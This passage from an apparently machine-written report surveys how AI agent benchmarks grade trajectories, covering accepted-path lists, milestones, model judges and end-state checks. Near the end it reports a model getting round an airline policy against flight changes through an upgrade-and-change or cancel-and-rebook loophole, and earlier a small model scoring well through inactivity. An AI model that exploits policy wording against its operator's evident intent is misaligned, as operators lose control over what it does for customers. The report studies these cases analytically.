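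But the reward also discourages valid alternatives. Suppose that two of the eight actions match, four are valid alternatives and two are wrong. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25. The training method subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each match a weight of +1.73 and each of the other six actions a weight of −0.58. The model learns to avoid the four valid alternatives as strongly as the two mistakes.

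GUI-Libra's main remedy is a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's action probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage of training. Some recent training methods omit this penalty, but when the researchers omitted it, the training reward kept rising while performance got worse on both recorded and live tests. The drop on recorded tests suggests that the model was overfitting to its training examples, which is a broader problem than failing to credit valid alternative actions.

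The theoretical argument for the penalty is that it limits both of the quantities missing from the match score. If the divergence on every screen is at most *ε*, then

*C* ≤ *C*₀ + *H* × √(2*ε*) / *ρ*

*η* ≤ *δ* + √(*ε*/2)

Here *C*₀ is the starting model's state-mismatch coefficient, *ρ* is the frequency of the rarest recorded screen, and *δ* is an upper limit on how often the starting model departs from the demonstrations. If *ε* is 0.02, the second limit is *δ* + 0.1, which is informative if *δ* is small. The first limit is far too loose, because with five steps and 40,000 equally common screens (roughly the number of steps in GUI-Libra's training set), it would allow *C* to rise by 40,000.

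The second formula also shows that the penalty keeps *η* low by keeping the agent close to the demonstrators rather than by giving it credit for other valid actions. This can make the match score a better guide to one model's progress, but it doesn't help when scoring another developer's agent that works differently.

The researchers compared recorded and live scores at many points during training. The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. These figures combine models of two sizes, which could account for part of the correlation. The penalty had a modest effect on live success. For the 3B model, a small penalty raised the AndroidWorld score from 21.7% to 25.2%, a difference of four tasks, and a penalty 50 times as large lowered it to 20.0%.

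When the model only has to click an element that the instruction describes, there is one step and usually one right answer. On this simpler task, scores on two separate tests rose together during training even without the penalty, with a correlation of about 0.98. This fits the explanation that the problem comes from several valid actions, long tasks or both.

The second remedy reduces the negative weights when few of the eight actions match, on the grounds that the mismatches may then include valid alternatives. It multiplies them by

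*λ* = min(*λ*₀ + *κ* × *p*, 1)

where *p* is the share of the eight actions that match. For the 4B model, *λ*₀ was 0.5 and *κ* was 1.5. With two matches, *p* is 0.25 and *λ* is 0.875, so −0.58 becomes about −0.51. With three or more matches, the full negative weight applies.

This raised the 4B model's AndroidWorld score from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a difference of four tasks, and its score on a live web test from 22.2% to 24.4%. However, few matches can also mean that the model is bad at the task, and the rule treats both cases the same way. *GUI-Libra* describes the method as sensitive to its settings. For the 7B model, it uses a negative *κ*, which reduces the negative weights only when more than 80% of the actions match, the opposite of what the method's rationale suggests.

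## Agent benchmarks that accept several paths

Some agent benchmarks reduce the penalty for valid alternatives by adding other accepted actions or routes to the original recording. Others require the agent to reach only certain points and let it choose how to get there. Both approaches still require someone to work out in advance what a valid run can look like.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, describe a task that is useful for comparing these designs. A user asks an agent to text a contact while the phone's mobile service is off. Suppose the reference path turns on the service, finds the number with search_contacts and sends the message. Three other agents also deliver it:

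- One reorders the steps, finding the number before it turns on the service.
- One uses a different tool, search_messages, and finds the number in an old conversation.
- One takes a shortcut. The user mentioned the number earlier, so the agent skips the lookup.

### Several accepted actions at each step

AgentNetBench, the desktop test with 100 tasks, has one recording per task, but Wang and colleagues added other valid actions at each step by hand. A click counts if it lands inside the box around an accepted target. The benchmark compares typed text by edit distance, but it requires keyboard shortcuts to match exactly and the agent to end the task at exactly the right step.

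With this method, the messaging test would credit only those of the three alternatives that the annotators had listed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the people who recorded their tasks may not know the most efficient methods, such as keyboard shortcuts, so someone else has to think of those. If the benchmark's published total of 2,143 actions includes every accepted option, each step has an average of only about 1.2 or 1.7 options, depending on which of two inconsistent step counts is right.

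In pilot studies for *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) found that non-expert annotators were better at correcting a list of candidate actions than at writing one from scratch. For 508 phone tasks, they had two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, propose actions for each screen. Annotators then removed wrong actions and added missing ones. Three people checked each screen's list and settled it by majority vote. This produced 12,339 accepted actions on 4,173 screens, an average of 2.95 per screen. The lists may favour agents built on the two models that proposed the candidates.

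From this average, Im and colleagues calculate that grading against a single recording has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action (1 − 1/2.95). This figure assumes that agents choose each valid action equally often, and the chance is lower if they favour the recorded one.

Both benchmarks continue along the recording whichever accepted action the agent chooses, and MobiBench also rewrites the agent's history to show the recorded action. An agent that starts the messaging task by looking up the number gets credit, but its history then shows that it turned on the service instead, so it has to propose the lookup again. It can get full marks without ever carrying out its own plan. But the annotators judged every accepted action on a screen that someone had reached, so the grader can't combine incompatible parts of two plans. MobiBench's verdicts agreed with those of human evaluators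 94.72% of the time, which suggests that judging each step separately usually works well.

### Merging demonstrations into a graph

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 phone tasks from older adults in China. They tested agents on 130 of them in live apps and used recordings for the other 119, because those tasks involve payments, private accounts or content that changes too often for a repeatable test. Such tasks are a strong reason to keep a reference, since a benchmark can't have every agent make real payments.

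Annotators recorded several valid demonstrations of each of these tasks. The researchers then matched equivalent screens by comparing page identifiers, distinctive text, app names and interface components, and merged each set of matches into one node of a graph. Each recorded action became an arrow between nodes. An agent can follow any arrow from its current node, and it succeeds if it reaches an end node and declares the task finished. Unlike in AgentNetBench or MobiBench, an agent that chooses an alternative action moves to the screen that action leads to.

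The graph accepts a reordering, a different tool or a shortcut if the demonstrations supply the necessary arrows. It rejects any action that nobody recorded on that screen, even a harmless detour.

Merging also creates paths that nobody recorded. Suppose two people send the text message by hand, and both pass through the same blank message screen:

| | Before the shared screen | After the shared screen |
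|---|---|---|
| First person | Turns on mobile service, opens the contact | Types and sends the message |
| Second person | Opens the contact | Taps the mobile-service switch, then types and sends the message |

The graph accepts either beginning with either ending, which makes four paths, including two that neither person took. One combines the second person's beginning with the first person's ending and never turns on the service. The other combines the first person's beginning with the second person's ending and turns the service on, then off again. Neither would deliver the message on a real phone, but both reach the end node, and the agent sees the message go out because the screens are recordings.

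The error comes from treating the two message screens as equivalent when the phone was in a different state. Checking the signal icon would distinguish them, but many settings don't show on the screen. Merging is safe if what happens after the shared screen doesn't depend on what happened before it. If one person had scrolled to the contact and the other had searched for it, and one had typed the text and the other had pasted it, all four paths would work. Two demonstrations that share *m* screens, and differ before, between and after them, give 2^(*m*+1) paths, so four shared screens give 32. The number of translations in HyTER's networks multiplies in the same way.

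Checking complete paths by hand avoids these false combinations but takes more work. According to *DetourBench* (2026), the CORE framework by Michelakis and colleagues builds its model of each task from tool paths that people have verified. However, *DetourBench* describes an efficiency measure, based on accepted paths, that is undefined when an agent takes an unexpected shortcut shorter than all of them.

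### Fixing the order only where one call needs another

In TRAJECT-Bench, He and colleagues store independent tool calls, such as a flight search and a hotel search, as an unordered set. They store calls that depend on earlier outputs as a chain with a fixed order. To build the chains, they drew a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output can be the second's input. For example, an arrow runs from a tool that lists airport codes to one that gives details of an airport.

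This design accepts independent calls in any order but rejects different tools and shortcuts. For example, an agent that already knows Heathrow's code is LHR still has to look it up. Skipping the lookup is a valid alternative for someone who only wants information about the airport, but if the benchmark is meant to measure tool use, it is arguably a failure to do what the test requires.

In the messaging task, the agent can turn on mobile service and find the number in either order, but it must do both before it sends the message. A set would wrongly allow it to send the message first, and a chain would wrongly reject one of the two valid orders. The dependency graph would also leave out the need for mobile service, because turning it on passes no data to send_message. To limit data costs and keep the evaluation reliable, He and colleagues left more complex graphs for later work.

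A reference can even determine what the agent sees during the run. In November 2026, *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* used TRAJECT-Bench to test agents that can retry their calls. If a call uses a tool outside the reference, or the reference tool with different parameters, the agent gets a failure message with an instruction to reconsider. A valid alternative therefore never returns a result, and the agent has to keep trying until it finds the reference call. The restriction is meant to keep the agents' final answers comparable with the benchmark's reference answers.

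### Milestones

ToolSandbox has a graph that fits the messaging task. Its nodes are *milestones*, which are events that must happen during the run:

1. The settings database shows that mobile service is on.
2. The agent calls search_contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls send_message with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a suitable text to the right number, after milestone 3.

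The grader rates how well each turn of the run matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then assigns a turn to each of the *m* milestones in whichever permitted order gives the highest average:

score = max over permitted assignments of (1/*m*) × (sum of the *m* match ratings)

Extra calls and failed attempts don't lower this score. An agent can get full marks if it tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and then completes the remaining steps. The agent that reorders the steps can also get full marks. The agents that use search_messages or skip the lookup miss milestone 2 and score 3/4, even though the message arrives. An agent that turns on the service and finds the number but never sends anything scores 2/4.

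For most actions that change something, Lu and colleagues check the database instead of the tool call, so another tool with the same effect would pass. A lookup changes nothing in the database, so its milestone has to name a tool. To limit the alternatives, they gave each subject area one general search tool. But they noticed that larger models tend to supply the coordinates of famous places from memory, while smaller ones look them up. The benchmark has 24 milestones for the coordinate lookup tool, so it may penalise larger models for a valid shortcut.

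ToolSandbox also has *minefields*, events that must not happen. If any part of a run matches one, the whole run scores zero. In one task, the agent can't find out the current time, so it would have to make up an input to call a tool that calculates the time elapsed. Calling that tool is therefore a minefield. Minefields can reward inactivity. On tasks that the available tools can't complete, a small Mistral model that often failed to call any tools scored 76.8, against 42.0 for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues call the smaller model's higher score a side effect rather than a sign of ability.

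One expert wrote the 1,032 scenarios, and a second tried to complete them by playing the role of the agent. The team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. Reusing milestones for reworded requests saved work, but Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones still takes deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the benchmark hard to expand.

Two years later, Shi and colleagues had a language model write the milestones for DynSTEER. DynSTEER aims for six candidate plans per task and keeps a step if it appears in a majority of the valid ones. The model's graphs included 82% of the tool operations in ToolSandbox's expert graphs, and 84% of the operations in the model's graphs were also in the experts'. The model missed about a quarter of the forbidden operations.

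The majority rule can exclude valid paths. If four of six plans use search_contacts and the other two find the number another way, the graph requires search_contacts even though the task can be done without it. Requiring all six plans to agree would fix this, but a single faulty plan could then remove a real requirement.

Crab, a benchmark described in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents*, also represents a task as a graph of sub-goals, each with its own check, and allows several paths to the target.

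### Key nodes on live websites

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to live websites. A *key node* is a step that every route to the goal must include. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, an agent has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort the list. It can arrive through the homepage or a search engine, and sort before or after filtering. Where possible, the grader checks the web address instead of the button the agent clicked, so minor changes to the page don't affect the grade.

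Grading by key nodes accepts different routes, reorderings and any shortcut that still passes through those nodes. Its handling of other shortcuts depends on whether the annotators thought of them. In the messaging task, annotators should not make search_contacts a key node, because the agent can get the number elsewhere. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may overlook valid paths and so penalise correct runs.

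One of the benchmark's tasks shows how this could happen. The agent has to add all the downloadable extras for the game *Dota 2* to a shopping cart, and the example key node is a click on one specific purchase button. An agent that added the extras one at a time could end up with the same cart and still fail.

Checking only the last key node would avoid some of these errors, but reaching that node proved that the agent had completed the task for only 46 of the 104 test tasks. The benchmark needs the earlier nodes because it can't inspect a live website's internal records.

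Pan and colleagues started with 780 tasks from Mind2Web, the set of recorded web tasks. They dropped 96 that no longer worked and 142 that were ambiguous or had key nodes that were hard to define. The remaining 542 tasks have 2,439 key nodes. One person annotated each task and two others reviewed it. Within three months, 7 tasks had expired and the recorded paths for 11 more had changed.

Live tests also cost money every time they are run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results for Online-Mind2Web, a later benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Ten of the listed runs cost between $171 and $1,610 each.

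### Effects on scores and rankings

MobiBench provides the most direct evidence that accepting more actions changes scores. Im and colleagues found that single-path data underestimated agents' performance by up to 16.09 percentage points, or 49.9% in relative terms. This maximum doesn't show whether the agents' ranking changed. AgentNetBench's comparison with live scores used the full lists of accepted actions, so it can't show how much difference the extra actions made.

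Pan and colleagues tested three models on 40 tasks, first by matching recorded actions and then with key nodes on live websites, and found a reversal between the two. MindAct is a model trained on Mind2Web demonstrations.

| Model | Recorded steps matched (%) | Live key nodes reached (%) | Tasks fully matched | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3 | 25.5 | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
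| GPT-4 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

MindAct ranked first on the recordings and last on the live sites. The GPT models may have benefited because key nodes accept more paths, but the websites had also changed in the year since MindAct was trained, and agents on the live sites had to deal with the results of their own actions. The difference in completed tasks was also small, at one task out of 40.

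Shi and colleagues scored the same ToolSandbox runs twice, once with the benchmark's own milestones and once with DynSTEER, so differences between runs couldn't affect the comparison. Five of the six pairs of models kept their order. The pair that switched had been only 0.06 points apart on a 100-point scale. However, DynSTEER also scores the quality of each stage and stops runs that seem hopeless, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accepting different paths.

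No study seems to have kept the runs and the grading method fixed, added accepted paths a few at a time, and tracked how the ranking of agents changes. Bojar and colleagues ran this kind of test with their Czech reference translations, but it is still unknown how many paths an agent benchmark needs before its ranking stabilises.

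## Language models as judges of an agent's steps

A benchmark that lists accepted paths or milestones credits only the alternatives its designers thought of. A *model judge*, a language model used to decide whether an output or trajectory is correct, could also credit a path that nobody listed. How well this works depends on what information the judge gets and, if that includes a reference, how closely the judge follows it.

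### What the judge has to go on

Some developers give the judge a reference trajectory. In the shop example, such a judge would find that X skipped find_customer and list_orders. It might treat them as unnecessary, because X already had the order number, or count them as missing steps. The reference contains the right refund amount, which makes Y's mistake easy to detect, but doesn't show which steps the shop requires.

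A judge given only the task and its rules can't penalise X for differing from a reference. If the rules include the refund policy, the judge can check whether X should have looked up the customer. But it has to work out what a correct run involves, and it can detect Y's wrong amount only if the task or a tool's output contains the right one.

A third option is a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the run. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a system whose rubric covers progress towards the goal, supporting evidence, tool handling and recovery from errors. These criteria don't specify which steps the agent must take. But a rubric can still impose a reference path, for example by requiring the agent to call find_customer before any refund.

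In all three set-ups, the judge usually works from a record of the run and can't inspect the shop's database. The record may also be incomplete. Phan and colleagues limit it to 50,000 characters to control costs, but runs in one of their two data sets averaged about 83,000. Their system keeps more output from steps with errors or warnings than from ordinary steps, so it may cut the text that would explain an unusual but valid choice.

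Phan and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench (2025), among other work, as evidence that examining a whole run reveals failures that a check of the final answer misses. In their own test, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the system found a fault in 69 of 73 runs. But all 73 runs had failed, so the test can't show how often the system rejects a valid run, and a judge that found fault with every run would have scored 100%.

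### TRACE, which judges without a reference path

Kim and colleagues developed TRACE after examining GTA, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with one ground-truth trajectory per request. They found other valid trajectories for the same requests, and argue that comparing agents against only one of them makes the evaluation less accurate. They also argue that simply giving a judge the whole transcript isn't a good solution, because judges become less reliable on long, complex inputs.

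TRACE instead builds an *evidence bank*. After each step, it adds the tool the agent called, the input and the output:

*e*ₜ = (tool, input, output)

*E*ₜ = {*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₜ}

The judge uses this record to score efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity. For efficiency, it picks out the smallest set of evidence that supports the final answer:

efficiency = (pieces of evidence needed) / (pieces of evidence collected)

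An agent that makes five calls but needs only four of the results scores 0.8. TRACE doesn't look for shorter paths the agent could have taken, so a roundabout run can score 1 if the answer depends on every call.

For hallucination, the judge checks whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the evidence it had already collected. For adaptivity, the judge checks whether the agent acknowledges when a tool fails and tries a sensible alternative.

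These definitions can penalise valid choices even without a reference path. Kim and colleagues count any use of knowledge from outside the evidence bank as hallucination, even when that knowledge is true. An agent that used Heathrow's code from memory would lose credit, as it would in TRAJECT-Bench. They also count repeating a call to a failed tool as a lack of adaptivity, although retrying is often reasonable after a timeout. TRACE also needs a reference answer, because Kim and colleagues score efficiency only for runs that end correctly.

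To test TRACE, they reordered GTA's ground-truth trajectories wherever the tools' dependencies allowed. They then inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and calls to unavailable tools followed by a suitable recovery. Because they had inserted the flaws themselves, they knew the correct label for each step. The table shows the percentage of steps each judge labelled correctly, first with the full transcript and then with TRACE.

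| Judge model | Unnecessary steps, transcript | Unnecessary steps, TRACE | Unsupported thoughts, transcript | Unsupported thoughts, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

The evidence bank helped the judges find unnecessary steps in this data. On a second data set, built from the m&m's benchmark, it made little difference to the four stronger models, but Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44.6% to 64.1%.

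Another test used only correct and efficient trajectories, so a good judge should have given all of them close to 100. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TRACE averaged 96.9. PIPA, an earlier method that checks each step for consistency with the previous state, averaged 84.0, and its scores varied about three times as much between valid paths. PIPA's scores fell when the agent had to handle several input files in parallel.

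The valid trajectories in this test differed only in the order of their tool calls, so the test shows that TRACE accepts reordering but not that it would accept a different tool or a shortcut like X's. The inserted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes agents actually make.

### Plans that people marked "Correct but Different"

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how judges treat alternatives, although nobody carried out the plans being judged. A model gets a task and a list of tools, and either writes a complete plan or predicts the next one to three steps. Gemini 3 Pro then judges the result using a reference solution, which Sun and colleagues describe as one feasible solution rather than the only one.

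Under the judge's instructions, deviating from the reference is not an error in itself. A different order counts as a logic error only if it causes a real problem, such as a step that needs a result the agent doesn't have yet. But other instructions could disadvantage alternatives. When judging individual steps, the judge must treat any ambiguity as an error. When judging complete plans, it must critically analyse any approach that differs fundamentally from the reference.

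Sun and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 720 predictions. *Precision* is the share of predictions the judge accepted that people also accepted, and *recall* is the share of predictions people accepted that the judge also accepted. The published figures imply that people accepted 413 predictions and rejected 307, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Correct but rejected (of 413) | Wrong but accepted (of 307) |
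|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.1 | 97.1 | 12 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 79.4 | 89.8 | 42 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 54 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 90.3 | 40 | 114 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.1 | 92.0 | 33 | 42 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of valid runs (here, valid plans and steps) that the grader marks as failures. For Gemini, it was 2.9% with the reference and 10.2% without it. The reference made Gemini less likely to reject correct work or accept wrong work. This is good evidence for keeping a reference, at least when the judge's instructions describe it as only one possible solution.

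The judges also differed in how many predictions they accepted. Claude accepted 487, far more than people did, while Gemini accepted 445 and GPT-5 only 387. Across the 12 tested models, Gemini's estimate of the success rate ranged from 1.7 percentage points below the human figure, for GPT-5, to 8.3 points above it, for a small InternVL model. Gemini overestimated its own success rate by 3.3 points, less than it did for several other models, so there is no clear sign that it favoured itself.

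For some of the correct predictions, Sun and colleagues recorded whether they followed the reference. They marked 54 as "Correct but Different" and 213 as standard correct cases. Each judge's agreement rate can be converted into the number of correct predictions it rejected:

| Judge | Agreement, different (%) | Rejected (of 54) | Agreement, standard (%) | Rejected (of 213) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
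| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6 | 4 | 98.1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4 | 3 | 95.8 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 96.3 | 2 | 90.1 | 21 |

Gemini's false negative rate was 7.4% for the alternatives and 1.9% for the standard cases. This difference is consistent with reference bias, but each group had only four errors. If the eight errors had fallen at random among the 267 cases, at least four would have landed among the 54 alternatives about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the false negative rate on the alternatives is roughly 3% to 18%.

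GPT-5 did the opposite, rejecting a larger share of the standard cases than of the alternatives. Together, the three judges rejected 5.6% of alternatives and 5.3% of standard cases. These figures don't show a general bias against alternatives, but 54 cases are too few to rule out a substantial bias in any one judge. The human labels are also uncertain, because Sun and colleagues labelled the predictions themselves and nobody ran the plans to confirm that they worked.

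### Judges with a right reference, a wrong one or none

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score the same tool calls with and without a reference. The calls came from five models. The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic business tasks, each with an easy, medium and hard version of the request. The judges gave separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the parameters, the order and the coverage of the request.

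A program scored the same four aspects by comparing the calls with the reference. Verma and colleagues then measured *alignment*, which is 100% minus the average difference between the judge's scores and the program's. A judge therefore gets a higher alignment score by agreeing with the program, even when the program's matching rule is too strict.

In one example from Verma and colleagues, a customer asks whether a payment looks unusual. The reference path checks the timing, then the amount, and then combines the two results. The agent checked the amount first, so only its last call was in the expected position, and the program gave it 0.33 for order. QwQ-32B, one of the judges, gave it full marks whether or not it saw the reference, because both separate checks came before the combined score. Verma and colleagues consider both scores defensible, but their measure counts the difference against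 the judge.

A human annotator checked the program's 480 scores on 120 hard requests and disagreed with 35. In many of these cases, the program had penalised valid alternatives, either extra parameters that the tool allows or differently named tools that do the same job.

Verma and colleagues also gave two judges a wrong reference, taken from another task with the same structure. The table shows their alignment, in percent, when scoring calls by Llama-3.3-70B. The last row shows roughly what a judge would get by giving full marks to everything, which equals the program's average score. (The table omits the hard requests because some of their figures are about three points lower than in the main results.)

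| Judge | Easy, right reference | Easy, none | Easy, wrong reference | Medium, right reference | Medium, none | Medium, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 95.7 | 92.5 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 86.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.6 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Full marks for everything | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

Without a reference, neither judge did better than it would have by giving everything full marks. The prompt for this condition made full marks the default, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the judges could assess the calls. A correct reference helped QwQ on the hard requests, raising its alignment from 84.4% to 87.5% in the main results.

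QwQ scored almost the same with the wrong reference as with none, so it probably ignored the wrong reference. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini, in contrast, anchors to any reference it gets, because its alignment was similar with the right and the wrong one. But the wrong reference came from a different task, so if Gemini had followed its content, it would have rejected nearly every call, and its alignment on easy requests would have been close to zero instead of 92.5%. A better explanation may be that having any reference changed how strictly Gemini marked.

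It is also unclear whether the right reference made Gemini too strict or too lenient. Verma and colleagues suggest that it penalised calls in a different but equally good order. However, the program penalises those calls too, so this should generally have raised the alignment. In their published examples, Gemini was too lenient. In one, the user wanted a growth rate, a storage temperature and a shelf life for some cheese, but the agent never calculated the shelf life. Gemini gave the order of the calls 0.5 without the reference and 1 with it. These examples can't show which error is more common, because Verma and colleagues selected them as cases where the reference had raised the score too far. The experiment shows that a reference can change a judge's scores, but not that it makes the judge reject valid alternatives.

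In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether judges follow a reference, using factual questions instead of trajectories. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade according to the reference. A judge counted as accurate if it accepted answers that matched the reference and rejected those that didn't, even when the reference was wrong. The table shows the results, in percent, for science questions where they replaced the reference with a randomly chosen answer of the same type.

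| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |

GPT-5 nearly always followed the wrong reference, while GPT-4o often relied on its own knowledge. The difference between the two conditions almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge already treated as correct. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

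Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge departs from the reference, but following the reference is harmful if it is wrong. Some recordings, such as AndroidControl's, contain mistakes, and a judge that behaved like GPT-5 would repeat them. A judge that relied on its own knowledge might correct some of them, but that knowledge wouldn't include a shop's order numbers or refund policy. The experiment also leaves out the most common problem with agent references, which is that they are correct but incomplete. In that case, the judge can accept the reference but must recognise that another path works too.

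A judge can also create its own reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a method in which the judge first answers the question itself, then compares the agent's answer with its own. Judges became better at detecting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but less accurate when it was wrong, because they could penalise a correct answer for disagreeing with theirs. Leaving out the official reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will accept valid alternatives.

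### Tests built by damaging a reference

Human labels are expensive, so *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes test cases by damaging good examples. For agents, a program changes a reference trajectory in one of nine ways, such as altering an argument, inserting an invented tool call or cutting the run off halfway. The judge then chooses between the original and the damaged version. The original is always the right choice, so nobody has to label the pairs.

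This test can show whether a judge overlooks obvious faults, but not whether it is biased against valid alternatives. The test never includes a valid alternative as a correct choice, so a judge that always preferred the trajectory closest to the reference would get a perfect score.

The test could even reward this bias, because one of the nine changes removes a step before the last one. If the reference contains an unnecessary lookup, removing it may produce a valid shortcut like X's. A judge that preferred this shortcut would be right, but BabelJudge would count its choice as an error. KC reports no results for trajectories, so how often this would happen is unknown.

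## Grading the end state: an airline benchmark and two coding benchmarks

End-state grading would pass Agent X and fail Agent Y, and it needs no list of accepted paths. But benchmark designers still have to define the right result, and they usually derive it from one reference solution. Valid work that differs from that solution in detail can still lose credit.

### Which checks τ²-bench uses

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench come from the company Sierra. An agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records while following a written policy. The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

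Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five kinds of check. Each task uses some of them:

| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Database | Whether the final records match the expected ones |
| Communication | Whether the agent gave the customer the required information |
| Status assertions | Whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as a working phone connection |
| Natural-language assertions | Whether the run fits a description, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause |
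| Action matching | Whether every expected action occurs somewhere in the run |

Only action matching compares the agent's actions with a list of expected actions. Telecom tasks use only status assertions. Airline and retail tasks pass or fail on the database and communication checks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

The expected database nevertheless comes from a reference path. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, explains that τ-bench's grader resets the data, replays the reference actions and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. τ²-bench kept this check. An agent can therefore look things up in any order, or not at all, as long as it leaves the right records. But if a task has two acceptable outcomes, the grader passes only the one the reference produces, and any mistake in the reference actions carries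 over into the expected database.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that on airline tasks, each additional deviation in an action that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92%. At the maximum, an agent with an 80% chance of success would drop to about 24%. Part of this effect comes from the grading method, since only actions that change the environment can make the final database wrong.

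### The customer with a basic economy ticket

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, lost credit on airline tasks for a solution whose validity is debatable. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark counts refusal as the correct response when a customer asks for one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two ways the model helped the customer instead.

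One method relied on the cabin rules, which let basic economy passengers change cabin and passengers in other cabins change flights. The model upgraded the ticket, with the customer paying the difference, and then changed the flight. It could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. The other method was to cancel the reservation and make a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to empathy. When one customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

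A refusal leaves the reservation unchanged, so these runs ended with a different database from the expected one and failed. A path grader would have failed them too, because a refusal involves neither an upgrade nor a new booking.

Anthropic's launch post calls the upgrade a legitimate solution, while its system card calls it a loophole that leads to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". Both readings are reasonable. The policy's text permits every step of the upgrade, the agent has no other way to know what the airline wants, and the airline sells a more expensive ticket. But a ban on changes has little effect if any customer can avoid it with a brief upgrade. This objection is much stronger when the agent downgrades the customer afterwards, because the customer then gets the flexibility without keeping the ticket that normally includes it.

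The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent any modification, direct or indirect. This suggests the model was following the text closely rather than ignoring it, but it doesn't settle what the original policy meant. A benchmark's designers could resolve the dispute by rewording the rule in this way, which would rule out the upgrade, or by accepting the upgraded reservation as a second correct result.

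Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which deals with the loopholes and with other faults in the tasks and their grading. The scores, in percent, are averages over five trials:

| Airline tasks | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Corrected | 87.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 led by 10 points on the corrected ones. A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%, which would put it behind. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 changed places, although the half-point gap between them on the corrected tasks is too small to matter. Anthropic describes the loophole-seeking as a behaviour of Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.1 also gained almost 15 points, so the loopholes probably explain only part of these changes. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since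 it wrote the corrections and its newest model gained the most, but Sierra later adopted several of its fixes. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

Other benchmarks also contain conflicting judgments about what a policy allows. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine of them in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. In one, PolicyGuardBench, where the task is to judge whether a summarised run broke a policy, they found 279 groups of identical inputs labelled both ways. On the benchmark's strict test set, any grader that treats identical inputs alike must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. That is a small share, and the summaries may omit details that distinguished the runs.

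### Faults in the airline tasks

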